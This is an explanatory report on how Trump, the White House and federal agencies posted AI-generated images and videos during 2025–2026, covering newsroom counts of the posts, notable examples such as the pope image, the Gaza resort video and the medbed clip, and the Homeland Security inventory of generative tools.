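# The Trump administration's use of AI-generated imagery in its first year, 2025–2026

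## Who posted AI imagery, how it was made and how often

Donald Trump is the first US president to use AI-generated imagery as a key tool of political communication, according to Chopra's January 2026 report for the news agency AFP, *Trump embraces AI deepfakes in political messaging*. In the first year of his second term, which began on 20 January 2025, Trump, the White House and several federal agencies regularly posted AI-generated pictures and videos. One picture showed Trump as the pope, and one video showed former president Barack Obama under arrest.

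Most counts so far cover two accounts. One is Trump's own on Truth Social, a social network owned by his media company. He usually posts there first, for a contractual reason. NPR's *Trump's Truth Social lays bare narrow obsessions of an extremely online president* (2026) cites a 2023 regulatory filing under which Trump generally had to post on Truth Social and wait six hours before putting the same post on another network. NPR could not confirm whether the agreement still holds. The network is small. In polling from around the 2024 election, 6% of people used it for news at least weekly, compared with 30% for X, formerly Twitter.

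The other account is the White House's official one on X, which has the grey check mark that X reserves for government accounts, according to PolitiFact (Tuquero, 2025). The two accounts sometimes work together. In February 2025 Trump likened himself to a king on Truth Social, and less than an hour later the White House posted an AI picture of him as one, according to the Associated Press article *Trump's team keeps posting AI portraits of him. We keep clicking*, on the radio station AM 920 The Answer's site.

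An AI-generated image or video is one that a generative model produced wholly or mainly. An AI-altered photograph is a real photograph whose content someone has changed with a generative tool. Huamani (2026) writes in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* that the administration has embraced cartoonlike AI imagery. Many viewers will recognise a cartoon as invention on sight. An altered photograph is harder to spot, because it keeps a real person in a real place and may change only one thing. The word deepfake can apply to either kind, and means realistic synthetic video, images or audio of a real person doing or saying something they did not.

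### How people make the images

Making such a picture takes little skill. The user types a description, or prompt, into a tool such as Grok or ChatGPT, and the tool returns an image. In one common design, the diffusion model, developers add random noise to an enormous collection of captioned pictures and train the software to remove it. To produce a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over many small steps, using the prompt to guide each step toward a picture that matches. The model can produce a recognisable famous face because the training collection contains so many photographs of it, or because the user supplied one.

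To fake speech on video, a voice-cloning tool learns the sound of a voice from recordings and reads a script in that voice, and a second tool redraws the speaker's mouth frame by frame to match. *How Trump Is Using Fake Imagery to Attack Enemies and Rouse Supporters* (2025), a New York Times review of Trump's posts, gives the example of a video of the actor Robert De Niro that Trump shared in 2024. Someone had generated a soundalike voice and replaced De Niro's lip movements to fit it. In September 2025 Trump posted a video that used an AI-generated voice to make the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer appear to disparage his own party.

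AI tools produced obvious fakes in 2022 but could generate lifelike video with sound by 2025. In an October 2025 review, *On Truth Social, Trump has embraced AI media to attack foes*, NBC News found that about a third of the AI items were videos. That same week, OpenAI released Sora 2, which put advanced video generation on millions of phones. Some posts carried credits, but NBC News often could not tell who had made an item or with what software.

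### How they reach the president's feed

Much of the imagery seems to come from other people. NBC News found that about two-thirds of the AI items were posted directly on Trump's account, while the rest were reposts of other accounts. Direct posts can still be other people's pictures, saved and uploaded again, and NBC News judged that many of the items, perhaps most, had first appeared elsewhere. NPR later described one way this happens, in which Trump, or whoever is using the account, takes a video from X, posts it on Truth Social without attribution, and then quotes that post alongside a screenshot of the X original.

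Trump was posting AI imagery before his second term. NPR (2024) traced one picture he reposted, of himself riding a lion, to a supporter on X. After he falsely claimed in a September 2024 debate that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets, people online began making AI pictures of him saving cats and dogs, and he posted a flurry of similar pictures himself. The technology outlet 404 Media dates his taste for AI imagery to this episode. At least one later image, which showed Trump receiving a Nobel Peace Prize, came from the Israeli government.

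Some suppliers are organised, such as the Dilley Meme Team, a group of content creators around Brenden Dilley, a podcaster and former congressional candidate. Dilley wrote during the 2024 campaign that "the truth no longer matters, all you have to do is go viral." His team made the video of Trump and the cabinet as Grim Reapers that the president posted during the October 2025 government shutdown. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, cites a December 2023 finding by The New York Times that Trump had posted the team's videos at least two dozen times since March 2023, though that count is not limited to AI videos.

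The key White House aide in posting to Trump's account is Natalie Harp, his executive assistant. DeBarros and Linskey (2026) reported in *The Late-Night Truth Social Storms*, a Wall Street Journal analysis, that Harp brings the president stacks of printed draft posts, many of which recycle material from other accounts. Trump approves some, and Harp logs on to his account and publishes them in batches, at times outside working hours. She typically does not show the drafts to the chief of staff's office, the communications aides or the national-security officials, which has frustrated some of them. By August 2026, according to the news site Zeteo, senior officials and friendly activists commonly asked Harp when they wanted something on the president's feed.

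White House officials told DeBarros and Linskey that Trump personally signs off on everything and posts some messages himself. It is less clear how closely he reviews what he approves. In February 2026 the account posted a video that included a depiction of Barack and Michelle Obama as apes. The White House said that a staffer had posted it "erroneously", but people familiar with the matter told the Journal that Harp had posted it at Trump's direction. Trump said he had looked only at the beginning.

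The White House has given different accounts of who was responsible for different posts. Trump said he had nothing to do with the picture of himself as pope and that somebody had made it "in fun". When Trump's account posted a fake news segment about "medbeds", an imaginary cure-all, the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that the president had seen the video and posted it. Leavitt has also told NPR that staff publish some posts from material Trump approved the day before. The White House did not reply when AFP asked in June 2026 how much of the feed was Trump's own work, according to an AFP report carried by Malay Mail (2026). The Journal's account of Harp's printouts concerns Truth Social and does not identify who makes or approves images for the White House account on X.

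### What the counts measure

At least four newsrooms have tried to count the AI posts on Truth Social. Tuquero found 36 between the inauguration and 23 October 2025: 21 promoted or sensationalised Trump and the administration, 12 degraded opponents and three pushed a message on an issue. She also found at least 14 AI posts on the White House's X account. The New York Times, publishing in the same week, counted at least 62 on Truth Social, but its count starts in late 2022 and includes at least 19 posts supporting the 2024 campaign. Its reporters used detection software and manual review. They excluded posts they could not clearly identify as AI and those that mainly showed real video edited with AI filters.

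NBC News reported "dozens" of AI posts since January 2025 and did not count another dozen that used older, cruder editing, such as a stretched photograph of Rosie O'Donnell. The most recent of the four counts, a Financial Times analysis republished by The Irish Times (2026), found at least 75 AI posts in 2026 up to late May. The Financial Times calls its method conservative and likely to undercount.

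| Count | Account and period | AI posts | What the method takes in or leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuquero, PolitiFact | Truth Social, 20 January to 23 October 2025 | 36 | Posts that used AI, including reposts |
| Tuquero, PolitiFact | White House on X, same period | At least 14 | Leaves out other agencies |
| NBC News | Truth Social, January to early October 2025 | "Dozens" | Leaves out cruder edits and the White House's X account |
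| The New York Times | Truth Social, late 2022 to October 2025 | At least 62 | Leaves out unclear cases and real video with AI filters |
| Financial Times, in The Irish Times | Truth Social, January to late May 2026 | At least 75 | Conservative, so probably too low |

Adding these figures together would count many posts twice, because the PolitiFact, NBC News and New York Times counts overlap for most of 2025. None of the four counts covers the whole first year. The gap between PolitiFact's last day and the start of the Financial Times count is more than two months long and includes 1 December 2025, when Trump's account posted nearly 160 times in under four hours. That was its busiest day of the term up to mid-May 2026.

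Comparing the counts is risky too, even when the numbers look alike. PolitiFact and The New York Times both have a category of 21 flattering posts, but PolitiFact's covers nine months and includes praise of the administration, while the newspaper's covers about three years and consists of fantastical pictures of Trump himself. A post that mixes real footage with a synthetic voice may count as AI in one review and be excluded from another. All the counts also depend on someone noticing the AI, which gets harder as the generators improve.

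The trend within each count is more reliable. PolitiFact's 36 posts average about four a month, but 15 of them came after 2 September 2025, and NBC News dated about half of its items to August and September. Of the 75 posts in the Financial Times figures, 57 are from the first three weeks of May 2026, eight are from April, and only about ten are from January to March. The pace in the first year was therefore probably about one AI post a week, with a rise toward the autumn, and the sharpest increase came months after that year ended.

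Even then, AI imagery made up a small part of what Trump posted. His account had published more than 2,700 posts in 2026 by the time of the Financial Times analysis, and the 75 with AI imagery were just under 3% of them. The share was higher in May, when the Daily Beast counted 861 posts of every kind. The 57 with AI imagery from the first three weeks alone were nearly 7% of that month's total.

The figures for the period after May 2026 cover single sprees. Raw Story's *Trump's 'insane' AI image posting spree alarms onlookers* (2026) reported more than 40 AI images in a few hours on one Sunday in July, more than the number of AI posts PolitiFact found in nine months of 2025. On the Sunday of Labor Day weekend in September, Trump posted dozens more over about ten hours, according to Gizmodo's *Trump’s Ten-Hour AI Social Media Bender Sparks Fresh Fears of Cognitive Decline*. The headline of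 a German report on the same weekend, Lada-Klein's *Donald Trump: 61 KI-Bilder in kürzester Zeit* (2026), gives 61 AI images, while its text gives 37 posts of all kinds for the Sunday. A photographer caught Harp holding a tablet behind Trump at dinner that evening. These sprees suggest heavier use than in 2025, but the counts can't be converted into a yearly total.

### Whether Trump was the first

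AFP's claim of a "first" is true as far as anyone has shown, but Joe Biden is the only other president who could have done the same thing, and only in the later part of his single term. Tools that could turn a typed sentence into a convincing picture reached the general public only around 2022, after Trump's first term had ended in January 2021.

Biden's re-election campaign prepared a task force in 2023 to respond to AI images and videos, according to the Wikipedia article *AI-generated content in American politics*. That suggests the campaign saw the technology as a threat, but it does not establish that Biden's accounts never used it, and none of the four newsroom reviews counted his posts for comparison. AFP and PolitiFact are also not independent sources for the claim that Trump's is the "first White House administration to embrace" AI imagery. AFP's Chopra credits that line to the Poynter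 Institute, which owns PolitiFact, and the line was written by PolitiFact's Tuquero.

Katherine Ognyanova, a communication scholar at Rutgers University, was more careful. She told Tuquero that presidents have distorted reality before, but that there is "no precedent for this regular dissemination of deepfakes from the Oval Office". Trump's first term supports her emphasis on regularity. Near the end of it, NPR found, the videos he posted came largely from Fox News and other right-leaning outlets or from the White House itself. The official setting is also new. Trump had posted AI pictures as a candidate, but from January 2025 he posted them as a sitting president, and by February an account with the government's check mark was posting them too.

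## What the president posted on Truth Social

Most of the AI posts on Trump's own account in 2025 flattered him or his administration. One of the first, posted six days after the inauguration, showed him in a pin-stripe suit and fedora beside a sign reading "FAFO", short for "f— around and find out". Tuquero found that users shared it 14,600 times, more than all but one of Trump's other AI posts up to late October. Other early pictures showed him roaring beside a lion and sitting behind stacks of money. After appointing himself head of the Kennedy Center, the national arts venue in Washington, he posted a picture of himself conducting an orchestra.

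### Flattering pictures

On the night of Friday 2 May 2025, Trump posted a picture of himself as pope, in a white cassock and mitre with a gold cross around his neck. Pope Francis had died less than two weeks before. Trump had attended the funeral, and the cardinals were to begin choosing a successor the following Wednesday (LAist, 2025). The White House reposted the picture on X shortly afterwards. Three days before the post, Trump had told a reporter "I'd like to be pope", according to *AI image of Trump as pope was 'not good'*, from the US Catholic bishops' conference (USCCB).

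Some of the criticism came from clergy on good terms with the president. Cardinal Timothy Dolan of New York, whom Trump had recently named to a religious liberty commission, said that the picture "wasn't good" and that he hoped Trump had nothing to do with it. Bishop Robert Barron of Minnesota, also on the commission, called it "a bad joke" but saw no disdain for the Church in it. Bishop Thomas Paprocki of Springfield, Illinois, wanted an apology.

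Trump denied knowing about the image of him as pope when a Fox News reporter raised it in the Oval Office on 5 May. "Maybe it was AI, but I know nothing about it," he said, according to Scanlon in *Trump dismisses criticism of AI image showing him as pope*. He also said that Catholics had "loved it", that only the "fake news media" objected, and that his wife "thought it was cute". If his denial is accurate, someone else posted the image on his account before the White House shared it. He did not say who had made it. Early news reports said only that the image appeared to be AI-generated, but Tuquero later listed it as AI-made without qualification.

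On 20 November 2025, Trump posted a video of himself playing football in the Oval Office with Cristiano Ronaldo, the Portuguese star. They dribble between the sofas and bounce shots off the president's desk. Ronaldo had attended a black-tie White House dinner two days earlier, during a visit by the Saudi crown prince. In the caption, signed "President DJT", Trump called Ronaldo "a GREAT GUY", according to GB News' *Donald Trump shares bizarre AI video after meeting Cristiano Ronaldo* (2025). NDTV reported that the clip had nearly 34 million views after Trump shared it on Instagram. Both outlets identified it as AI-generated, but neither named its maker. Ronaldo publicly thanked Trump for the invitation, but neither outlet reported any comment from him on the video.

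### Policies as pictures

On 4 February 2025, at a news conference with the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, Trump suggested moving Gaza's roughly two million Palestinians elsewhere and turning the territory into the "Riviera of the Middle East". Three weeks later, on the night of 25 February, he posted a 33-second AI-generated video of Gaza as a resort on Truth Social and Instagram, without a caption. In the video, people walk out of a rubble-strewn street onto a beach lined with palm trees and yachts. Trump and Netanyahu sip cocktails by a pool, Elon Musk dances under falling banknotes, and a giant golden statue of Trump stands over the resort. The soundtrack is an AI-generated song with the lyric "Donald's coming to set you free".

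By the next afternoon the clip had more than 29 million views on Instagram, and some commenters asked whether hackers had taken over the president's accounts, according to *Gaza as gold resort posted on Trump social media* (2025), an AFP report published by RTHK.

Solo Avital and Ariel Vromen made the video. They are Israeli-born filmmakers in the United States whose company makes commercials partly with AI. According to NBC Boston's *'Trump Gaza' AI video creators*, they were testing Arcana, an AI video tool, and had given themselves eight hours to make something, but had no subject until Trump announced his plan on television. Vromen was in Las Vegas at the time, which suggested the look. They finished on 6 February, according to records they showed NBC News.

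Neither filmmaker knows how Trump got the video. Vromen posted it on Instagram for about three hours, then took it down because some brands had misunderstood it. He had also sent an early version to the actor Mel Gibson, whom Trump had named a special ambassador to Hollywood, but the filmmakers said Gibson denied passing it on. Several pro-Israel accounts shared the clip in the days after Vromen's post, so copies were publicly available online.

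Both men called the video satire but did not quite agree on its target. Avital told the Guardian that Trump's plan was a "megalomaniac idea", according to The Jerusalem Post. Vromen thought the plan was one of the few forward-looking proposals for Gaza and told NBC News that the resort would be a "gazillion times better" than the present. He said the bearded dancers in bikinis were meant to mock Hamas. Both were annoyed at how Trump had used their work. Vromen said the president had "stolen" it, and both wished he had given some context or credit.

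Avital told the BBC that viewers would be unable to tell such a video from filmed footage if its makers spent about a week on it (Nolan, 2025, *Trump Gaza AI video creators say they intended for it to be satire*). By 8 March he wanted a ban on AI for political purposes (Reuters, 2025, *'Ban AI for political use,' says co-creator of Trump Gaza AI video*).

People in Gaza who saw the clip took it as a statement of what Trump wanted. *Trump's social media video garners pushback from Arabs and Muslims* (McCammon, Al-Shalchi and Baba, 2025) quotes Mohamed Abdelrahman, 20, as saying, "We won't be lured by a few statues and money." Faye Nemer, a Trump voter who runs a Middle Eastern and North African chamber of commerce in Dearborn, Michigan, asked him to remove the video. Bassem Naim, a senior Hamas official, said Trump was again ignoring the culture and interests of Gaza's people.

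Replying for the White House, deputy press secretary Anna Kelly did not describe the video as a joke but called Trump "a visionary" whose plan would let Palestinians "resettle in new, beautiful communities".

Trump used pictures in the same way for other proposals. He posted a picture of himself on a mountain next to a Canadian flag to accompany his suggestion that Canada become the 51st state. When critics objected to his accepting a luxury jet from Qatar, he shared an AI image of the Statue of Liberty wearing a sign that read "gift from a foreign nation".

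The most menacing picture of this kind appeared on 6 September, while Trump was considering sending the National Guard to Chicago. It showed him in a scene from *Apocalypse Now*, the 1979 Vietnam War film, under the title "Chipocalypse Now". The caption changed the film's best-known line to "I love the smell of deportations in the morning" and added that Chicago was "about to find out why it's called the Department of WAR", the administration's new name for the Department of Defense. The New York Times classed the image as AI-generated but did not identify its maker.

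### Attacks on opponents

On 20 July 2025 Trump posted an 86-second video in which FBI agents arrest Barack Obama. The first 40 seconds or so are real footage of Obama, Joe Biden, Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats declaring that "no one is above the law", set to the theme from the television comedy *Curb Your Enthusiasm*. The rest is AI-generated and set to the Village People song "Y.M.C.A." Agents force Obama to his knees in the Oval Office and handcuff him while Trump watches and smiles, and the last scene shows Obama in a cell, wearing an orange jumpsuit.

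NewsNation's *Trump posts AI-generated video of Obama being arrested* attributes the video to a TikTok user, @neo8171. According to DW's *Fact check* (2025), the user had only about 8,000 followers, and the account's watermark was still visible in Trump's post.

Two days before the post, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had accused Obama's officials of manufacturing intelligence about Russian interference in the 2016 election. She said she was sending documents to the Justice Department for a criminal referral, PolitiFact reported. A bipartisan Senate investigation had already endorsed the intelligence agencies' findings on Russia. After the arrest video, Trump posted another video showing men in suits handcuffed outside the Capitol. He also shared a grid of fake mugshots of Obama and his officials, titled "The Shady Bunch".

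The arrest in the video was invented, though a few Truth Social users asked whether it was real. Trump was serious about the accusation behind it, and on 22 July he made much the same accusation in person. "This was treason," he said of Obama and his officials in the Oval Office, and he called for "very severe consequences" (Forrester, 2025, *Trump accuses Obama of 'treason' in the Oval Office*). Obama's spokesperson called the allegations "ridiculous and a weak attempt at distraction", but the quoted statement did not mention the video. Critics in both parties thought Trump was trying to draw attention away from the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

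Trump posted more attacks in September. One video showed JB Pritzker, the Democratic governor of Illinois, and Chris Christie, a Republican critic of Trump, as sumo wrestlers. Another built on an unproven claim of insider trading by showing Pelosi complaining that she could no longer get insider information for her trades.

On 29 September, two days before a government shutdown, Trump posted an altered video of Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leaders in the House and Senate. He had just met them to discuss government funding. The video was reshared 19,400 times, more than any other AI post Tuquero found. In it, Jeffries, who is Black, wears a fake moustache and a sombrero while mariachi music plays. An AI-generated Schumer voice says "Nobody likes Democrats anymore" and suggests giving "all these illegals free healthcare" so that they will vote for the party. The Washington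 Examiner's *Jeffries's criticism of Trump's AI video sparks another video* quotes the fake speech at length.

The script exaggerated a claim Republicans were making seriously, that Democrats were shutting down the government to give free health care to immigrants without legal status. Democrats said they wanted to extend health insurance tax credits, and Tuquero called the Republican claim false. Weigel (2025) reported in *What the shutdown meme war says about both parties* that the sombrero joke started on pro-Trump social media accounts before it reached the president.

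CNN reported that Jeffries wrote "Bigotry will get you nowhere" on X shortly after the post, and that Schumer replied there moments later. Jeffries repeated the line that evening on MSNBC, according to a release from the Office of Hakeem Jeffries, *LEADER JEFFRIES ON MSNBC* (2025). Trump's next post, on the night of 30 September, was a version of that interview with four AI copies of himself added as a mariachi band. The next afternoon, screens in the White House briefing room played both videos on a loop, according to a press pool report kept by The American Presidency Project (2025).

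Axios' *Why Trump and Republicans keep sharing videos of Democrats in sombreros* (2025) collected responses from both sides. Jeffries called the first video racist and challenged Trump to "say it to my face". Schumer said the president was trolling "like a 10-year-old". Juan Proaño, head of the League of United Latin American Citizens, said the sombrero is a source of pride in Mexican culture, but American cartoonists have long used it to portray Mexicans as lazy. Vice President JD Vance said he found the videos "funny" and asked reporters whether Jeffries was "a Mexican-American that is offended". A White House spokesperson said the "sombreros will continue until the Democrats reopen the government". But Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told a Democratic colleague that the video "wasn't my style".

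Trump's last big attack of the year targeted ordinary people as well as politicians. On 18 October, protesters marched across the country under the slogan "No Kings". That night Trump posted a 19-second video of himself wearing a crown and flying a fighter jet marked "KING TRUMP", which dumps brown sludge on crowds in what looks like Times Square. He posted it without comment, according to TheWrap's *Donald Trump Shares AI-Generated Video of Himself Dropping Feces*. Axios' *Trump posts fake video in "KING TRUMP" jet* (2025) noted a watermark crediting the account @XERIAS_X.

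The clip is mostly AI-generated, but one of its targets is a real person, Harry Sisson, a 23-year-old Democratic influencer. Mediaite's *Trump Posts Bizarre AI Video in Which He Airdrops Feces* found that it includes footage Sisson had posted from the New York protest. In WBUR's *Harry Sisson on appearing in AI video shared by Trump* (2025), Sisson said he had to watch the video "a couple of times to process" it. Trump told reporters the same weekend, "I'm not a king," and said the protesters did not represent the country. Johnson, who had disliked the sombreros, defended this video as satire.

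The soundtrack was "Danger Zone", which Kenny Loggins recorded for the 1986 film *Top Gun*. Loggins told NPR that this was "an unauthorized use" of his performance and that nobody had asked his permission. The White House replied with a line from the film, "I FEEL THE NEED FOR SPEED", according to the Associated Press' *White House responds to Kenny Loggins’ demand it stop using ‘Danger Zone’* (2025).

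### The medbed news report

At 10:19 pm on 27 September, two days before the first sombrero video, Trump's account posted what looked like a Fox News segment. In it, an AI version of his daughter-in-law Lara Trump, who hosts a programme on the network, announces a "historic new healthcare system". An AI version of the president then says, "Every American will soon receive their own medbed card." The cards would admit people to new hospitals with the latest technology.

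Followers of QAnon, a far-right conspiracy movement, believe that these imaginary beds can cure any disease, reverse ageing and regrow limbs, and that militaries are hiding them.

Liptak and O'Sullivan reported for CNN, in *Trump shares apparent AI video promoting 'medbed' conspiracy theory*, that the segment never aired on Fox News. A DW *Fact check* (2025) found several signs of AI: Lara Trump's lips do not match her words, the fingers on a doctor's hand run together, and a small equestrian statue behind the president is larger than the real one in the Oval Office. The journalist Jacqueline Sweet traced the claim in the video to an Instagram page that no longer exists, according to AlterNet's *'Depraved': Trump's latest social media gaffe*, which cited the news site Salon, but her finding does not establish who made the clip.

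The post disappeared within hours. Leavitt, the press secretary, defended Trump's right to post and delete it. "It's his social media," she said, and she described his openness as "quite refreshing", according to Democracy Now!'s *Trump Posts, Then Deletes, Deepfake Video Promoting “Medbed” Conspiracy Theory* (2025). When a reporter asked what he had meant to communicate, she said he liked to share memes and other people's videos. It remains unclear whether Trump knew that the clip was fake, even though it showed him announcing a policy that he had never announced.

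### How the posts changed during 2025

| Date in 2025 | Post | Form | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | "Trump Gaza" | AI video | Solo Avital and Ariel Vromen |
| 2 May | Trump as pope | AI image | Not identified |
| 20 July | Obama's arrest | Real clips, then AI video | TikTok user @neo8171 |
| 6 September | "Chipocalypse Now" | AI image | Not identified |
| 27 September | Medbed report | AI video | Not identified |
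| 29 September | Jeffries and Schumer | Altered video, synthetic voice | Not identified |
| 18 October | "King Trump" jet | AI video with some real footage | @XERIAS_X |
| 20 November | Football with Ronaldo | AI video | Not identified |

The best-known posts from late September onwards were all videos, which is consistent with The New York Times's finding that his imagery grew more sophisticated as the tools did. However, these posts are weak evidence about the whole feed because they are the ones that drew the most news coverage. He had also already posted an AI video, "Trump Gaza", in February.

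Better tools did not always make the posts more believable. The jet video is much more polished than an early AI picture, but viewers can tell without checking that the president did not bomb Times Square with sewage. The medbed report has visible mistakes but is easier to mistake for real because it copies an ordinary television format. The fake Schumer voice is somewhere in between because it sounds plausible but the script does not.

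The shift toward attacks is clearer. Tuquero found that the September and October posts were often about Trump's opponents and the government shutdown, whereas most of her examples from the first two months showed Trump himself. The shutdown probably explains part of this, since Trump was fighting with particular Democrats every day. On the second day of the shutdown, he posted the Grim Reaper video, which showed his budget director, Russell Vought, as the Reaper. A week earlier, Vought's office had told agencies to plan permanent job cuts. Trump also kept posting flattering videos of himself, such as the Ronaldo clip.

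### Posts from January to April 2026

In January 2026 Trump shared an image of himself planting the American flag in Greenland, the Danish territory he wanted the United States to acquire. The Financial Times article in The Irish Times includes it among several of his AI posts that cast him as an action hero.

The video that showed the Obamas as apes followed in February. Most of it concerns supposed fraud in the 2020 election. Near the end, the faces of Barack and Michelle Obama appear on the bodies of cartoon apes dancing in a jungle to "The Lion Sleeps Tonight", with Trump as a lion. The Daily Beast identified the clip's maker as Xerias, who had also made the jet video. The Financial Times treats the clip as part of Trump's AI imagery, although pasting a face onto a cartoon body does not require generative AI.

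Leavitt first told critics to "stop the fake outrage". The post was removed after about 12 hours, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Trump said he had not seen the whole clip and refused to apologise, saying, "I didn't make a mistake." Obama responded about a week later in an interview with the YouTuber Brian Tyler Cohen. He spoke of a "clown show" on social media and television and said that people who once felt bound to respect the office no longer seemed to feel any shame, WYSU (2026) reported.

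In April Trump posted an AI image of himself as a Jesus-like figure. This time the complaints came from the religious right. The conservative activist Riley Gaines wrote that "a little humility would serve him well" and that "God shall not be mocked". Trump said the picture showed him "as a doctor, making people better". The image was taken down during a scheduled meeting of his Religious Liberty Commission. The expected speakers included Cardinal Dolan and Bishop Barron, the two members who had criticised the picture of him as pope a year earlier.

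## How the White House and federal agencies used AI imagery

By Tuquero's count, the White House posted AI imagery on its X account less often than Trump did on Truth Social. But the X account belongs to the government and had 2.9 million followers. Several of its AI pictures were about arrests and deportations. By the summer of 2025, federal departments were posting AI imagery too.

### The White House account

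On 19 February 2025 the White House posted a picture of Trump in a crown on X, Instagram and Facebook. It looked like a Time magazine cover, with the same typeface and red border, but was titled "Trump". The administration had moved to end congestion pricing, New York City's charge for driving into the busiest part of Manhattan. The caption quoted Trump's announcement, which declared the charge dead and ended with "LONG LIVE THE KING!" Schenk (2025), in *AI Image Of President Trump Wearing Crown On Magazine Cover*, confirmed that the post was genuine and ran the picture through two AI detectors, which both rated it at least 99% likely to be AI-generated.

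On 27 March, the White House posted an AI picture, based on a real arrest, of a Dominican woman crying as immigration officers detained her. It was in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company behind *Spirited Away*. AI pictures in that style were a craze online at the time. After people complained, Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, wrote on X that Americans should be upset about the woman's earlier conviction for trafficking fentanyl, not about the cartoon, according to Michigan Public's *What's behind the Trump administration's immigration memes?*, an NPR report. He added, "The arrests will continue. The memes will continue," and the second sentence became a White House slogan.

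In an article published by The Guardian Nigeria as *Meme politics*, AFP took the cartoon as a sign that the official account had adopted the habits of internet trolls and often celebrated other people's suffering. According to Index on Censorship's *Memes* (2025), the White House used the Ghibli style again in April for a poster of Trump and Vance, with a quote from an interview in which Vance discussed deportations to El Salvador.

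Other posts flattered the president, much as his own feed did. On 4 May, two days after the picture of him as pope, the White House marked Star Wars Day with an image of a muscular Trump as a Jedi knight. In the caption, it accused "Radical Left Lunatics" of trying to bring murderers and gang members "back into our Galaxy". *From Superman to Jedi* (Al Mahmoud, 2025) notes that some commenters asked why he was holding a red lightsaber, which villains use in the films.

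The White House posted an image of Trump as Superman on 10 July, the day before a new Superman film opened. The picture copied the film's publicity material and put Trump's face on the hero's body, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House social media team posts image of Trump as Superman* (2025). Al Mahmoud and Tuquero describe it as AI-made, while NPR says it was "apparently" AI-made. NPR's caution is reasonable because ordinary editing software could produce the same picture. The next day the White House wrote on X, "Nowhere in the Constitution does it say we can't post banger memes." Later in July it posted a video of a golden White House and dismissed the "haters" who said it was AI.

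On 23 September the White House posted an AI picture of Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, in tears and dressed as Madonna in *Evita*, the 1996 film about the former Argentine first lady Eva Perón. Warren had criticised Trump's financial support for Argentina's president, Javier Milei. During the government shutdown, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also posted an "Evita" image with Warren's face. He told her to come down from the balcony and vote to reopen the government, and called her an "American Peronist", El Cronista reported in Spanish.

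Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, calls artificial pictures of the administration's targets crying "a house style of sorts" for the White House account. The Ghibli cartoon and the Warren picture fit this style. So does a real photograph of a woman arrested in Minnesota, which the White House altered in January 2026 to make her appear to be sobbing.

Other targets had much less power than Warren, who could answer from the Senate. In September 2025 the White House posted an AI caricature of a Guatemalan man with dwarfism whom ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, had detained and deported. The image was in the style of Labubu dolls, a popular collectible, according to the OECD's *White House Uses AI-Generated Image to Mock Detained Migrant, Sparking Outrage* (2025). This source is an entry in a database of AI incidents, and its summary is AI-generated. *The Disintegration of Free Speech*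 (2026) cites a report in The Independent on a Pixar-style AI meme about Somalis that the White House posted around the new year, after claims of fraud at daycare centres in Minnesota.

The posts continued after the first year. On 5 May 2026, during the Mexican-American celebration of Cinco de Mayo, the White House posted an AI-generated picture of Jeffries and Schumer in huge hats, drinking margaritas in front of a border wall. A sign behind them read "I love illegal immigrants", according to Que Onnda's *White House sparks outrage with AI image for 5 de mayo* (2026).

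By November 2026, a fake White House post was plausible enough to need checking. Lead Stories' *NO Evidence White House Posted Image Showing Trump As A British Redcoat* (2026) found no evidence that the White House had posted an AI picture of Trump in an 18th-century British uniform with the slogan "Patriots in Control". The same fact-checking site had confirmed 21 months earlier that the image of Trump wearing a crown was a real White House post.

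### Homeland Security's alligators

On 28 June 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) posted an AI image of four alligators outside a prison, with the caption "Coming soon!" The alligators wore caps of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which is part of DHS. The prison was "Alligator Alcatraz", a detention centre then under construction on an old airfield in the Florida Everglades. The name refers to the alligators that would surround anyone who escaped.

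The Department of Homeland Security posted an AI-generated image of alligators wearing ICE hats. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, called the picture "amusing" and "obviously" AI-generated in *DHS Posts AI Image of Alligators in ICE Hats* (2025). Lubin quoted critics who saw a "horrendous lack of humanity" in *Trump administration taunts detained migrants with ICE alligators at proposed Florida prison*. Nobody could mistake the image for a news photograph, so the dispute was about taste and cruelty. But Ruiz notes in *Swamp Slop and Fake Moats* that the tone was so flippant that news outlets had to confirm the post was official.

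Within a week, after Trump toured the site, the White House posted its own version, an AI image of him standing beside three alligators in ICE caps, according to MEAWW's *White House slammed over wild AI image of Trump* (2025).

ICE and the other immigration agencies posted a great deal in 2025, including arrest videos, recruitment advertisements, Bible verses and a celebration of "Christmas after mass deportations". GovTech's *DHS Using Google and Adobe AI to Make Videos*, a reprint of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some of this material, especially the videos, looks AI-generated. Until January 2026, the public did not know which generators the Department of Homeland Security might be using.

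### The Homeland Security inventory

DHS published its yearly inventory of AI uses on 28 January 2026. A 2020 executive order from Trump's first term introduced the inventory requirement, and Congress later wrote it into law, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The inventory lists more than 200 active uses. Law enforcement was the most common purpose, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). One entry concerns "editing images, videos or other public affairs materials using AI".

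That entry lists two products, Google's Veo 3 and Adobe Firefly, with an estimated 100 to 1,000 DHS licences for them. DHS uses Veo 3 through Flow, a Google filmmaking tool in which a user can generate clips with speech and background noise, then assemble them into a finished video. Firefly can generate still images, video, soundtracks and speech. GovTech describes the entry as the first concrete evidence that DHS used such generators for content it shared with the public.

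The inventory does not link either tool to any particular post, so it does not show whether Firefly made the alligators or whether a recruitment video that looks synthetic was made with AI. The file itself does not always show this either, because the watermark Adobe offers to identify AI-made videos can disappear when someone uploads the video to another site.

The number of licences is hard to interpret too. The top of the range is ten times the bottom, and a person with a licence may use the tool often or never. DHS also includes airport security and the Coast Guard, so some of the licences may have nothing to do with immigration. The inventory doesn't cover other parts of the government, such as the White House and the Labor Department.

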